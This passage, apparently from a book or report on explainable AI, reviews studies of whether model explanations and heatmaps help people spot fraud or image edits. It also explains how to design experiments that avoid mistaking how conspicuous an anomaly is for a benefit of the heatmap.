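Fraud analysts do a similar task with a list of transaction details instead of an image. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment with Feedzai, a financial technology company. Its analysts judged real past online purchases, and the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent. The analysts saw either a model's score alone or the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, three methods that attribute the score to details of the transaction.

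None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. They were professionals judging real cases, so the result is more relevant to practice than those of most experiments with crowdworkers. It does not rule out a small benefit. A list of important details is also easier to read than a heatmap, but it does not show people where to look.

The researchers also trained programs to make the same decisions from the same information, with and without explanations. The programs' results agreed with the analysts' results. This suggests that the explanations added little useful information to the score and the transaction, so better training for the analysts might not have helped much.

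In a second experiment, participants compared a short text with several candidate documents, a simplified version of matching conference submissions with reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores.

Chen and Talwalkar then tried a different kind of highlight, which marked passages in the candidate documents that resembled the text. People who saw these highlights did better than both other groups. The highlights pointed to the relevant passage, as a box around a lesion would for a radiologist, but did not explain the model.

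### Edited photographs and the visibility of an anomaly

Some anomalies are much easier to see than others, whatever aid the viewer has. Krinsky and colleagues studied this with 130 photographs, each with part of another picture carefully inserted. Sixty-five people took part without heatmaps, and five looked at each photograph. They first drew boxes around whatever caught their attention, and then around anything they thought was edited.

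The researchers divided the photographs into five groups by how much attention the edited area had attracted. They scored the second set of boxes by AUC, which measures how well the boxes separate edited pixels from unedited ones. The AUC rose steadily from about 0.62 in the group whose edits had attracted the least attention to 0.89 in the group whose edits had attracted the most.

Some of this rise may come from people who saw nothing suspicious and drew boxes around the same eye-catching objects again. The score penalises boxes over unedited areas, but these people would still score well whenever the edited object was one of the eye-catching ones. Every photograph contained an edit, so the study cannot show how often people would have marked an eye-catching object as suspicious in an unedited photograph.

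A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it changed how conspicuous the edits were. A program used the locations of the edits to adjust the photographs' colours and contrast so that the edited areas stood out, and detection improved in a new round of five responses per photograph. The adjustments therefore resembled an oracle heatmap that guides the eye without covering the picture. But people may have noticed the new colours instead of the original edits.

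Like people, programs that detect edits did worse on less conspicuous edits. In a set of about 2,000 photographs, one detector's AUC rose from 0.71 for the least conspicuous edits to 0.90 for the most conspicuous. A heatmap from such a detector would tend to be least reliable for the edits that people most need help finding.

This can mislead anyone testing heatmaps. Suppose an experimenter plants 100 conspicuous anomalies and 100 faint ones, and people find 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 30 per cent of the faint ones unaided. A heatmap marks 95 of the conspicuous anomalies and 20 of the faint ones. Even if nobody looks at the map, people will find about 80 per cent of the marked anomalies and 34 per cent of the unmarked ones. An experimenter who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the map had more than doubled the detection rate.

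To avoid this, the experimenter has to compare results for the same anomaly. One group can see the image with no map, a second can see it with a map that marks the anomaly, and a third can see it with a map that marks somewhere else. As in other planted-signal tests, all three groups should see any prediction the model makes, and some images should contain no anomaly.

The experimenter can also adjust how visible a planted anomaly is. A program can insert the same artificial nodule at several levels of contrast, and a group without heatmaps can be tested to establish how often people find it at each level. Nearly everyone will find it without help at the highest contrast, while at the lowest people may not recognise it even when the heatmap highlights it. A heatmap can improve detection only between these extremes, so a test that plants all its anomalies at one level may miss that range.
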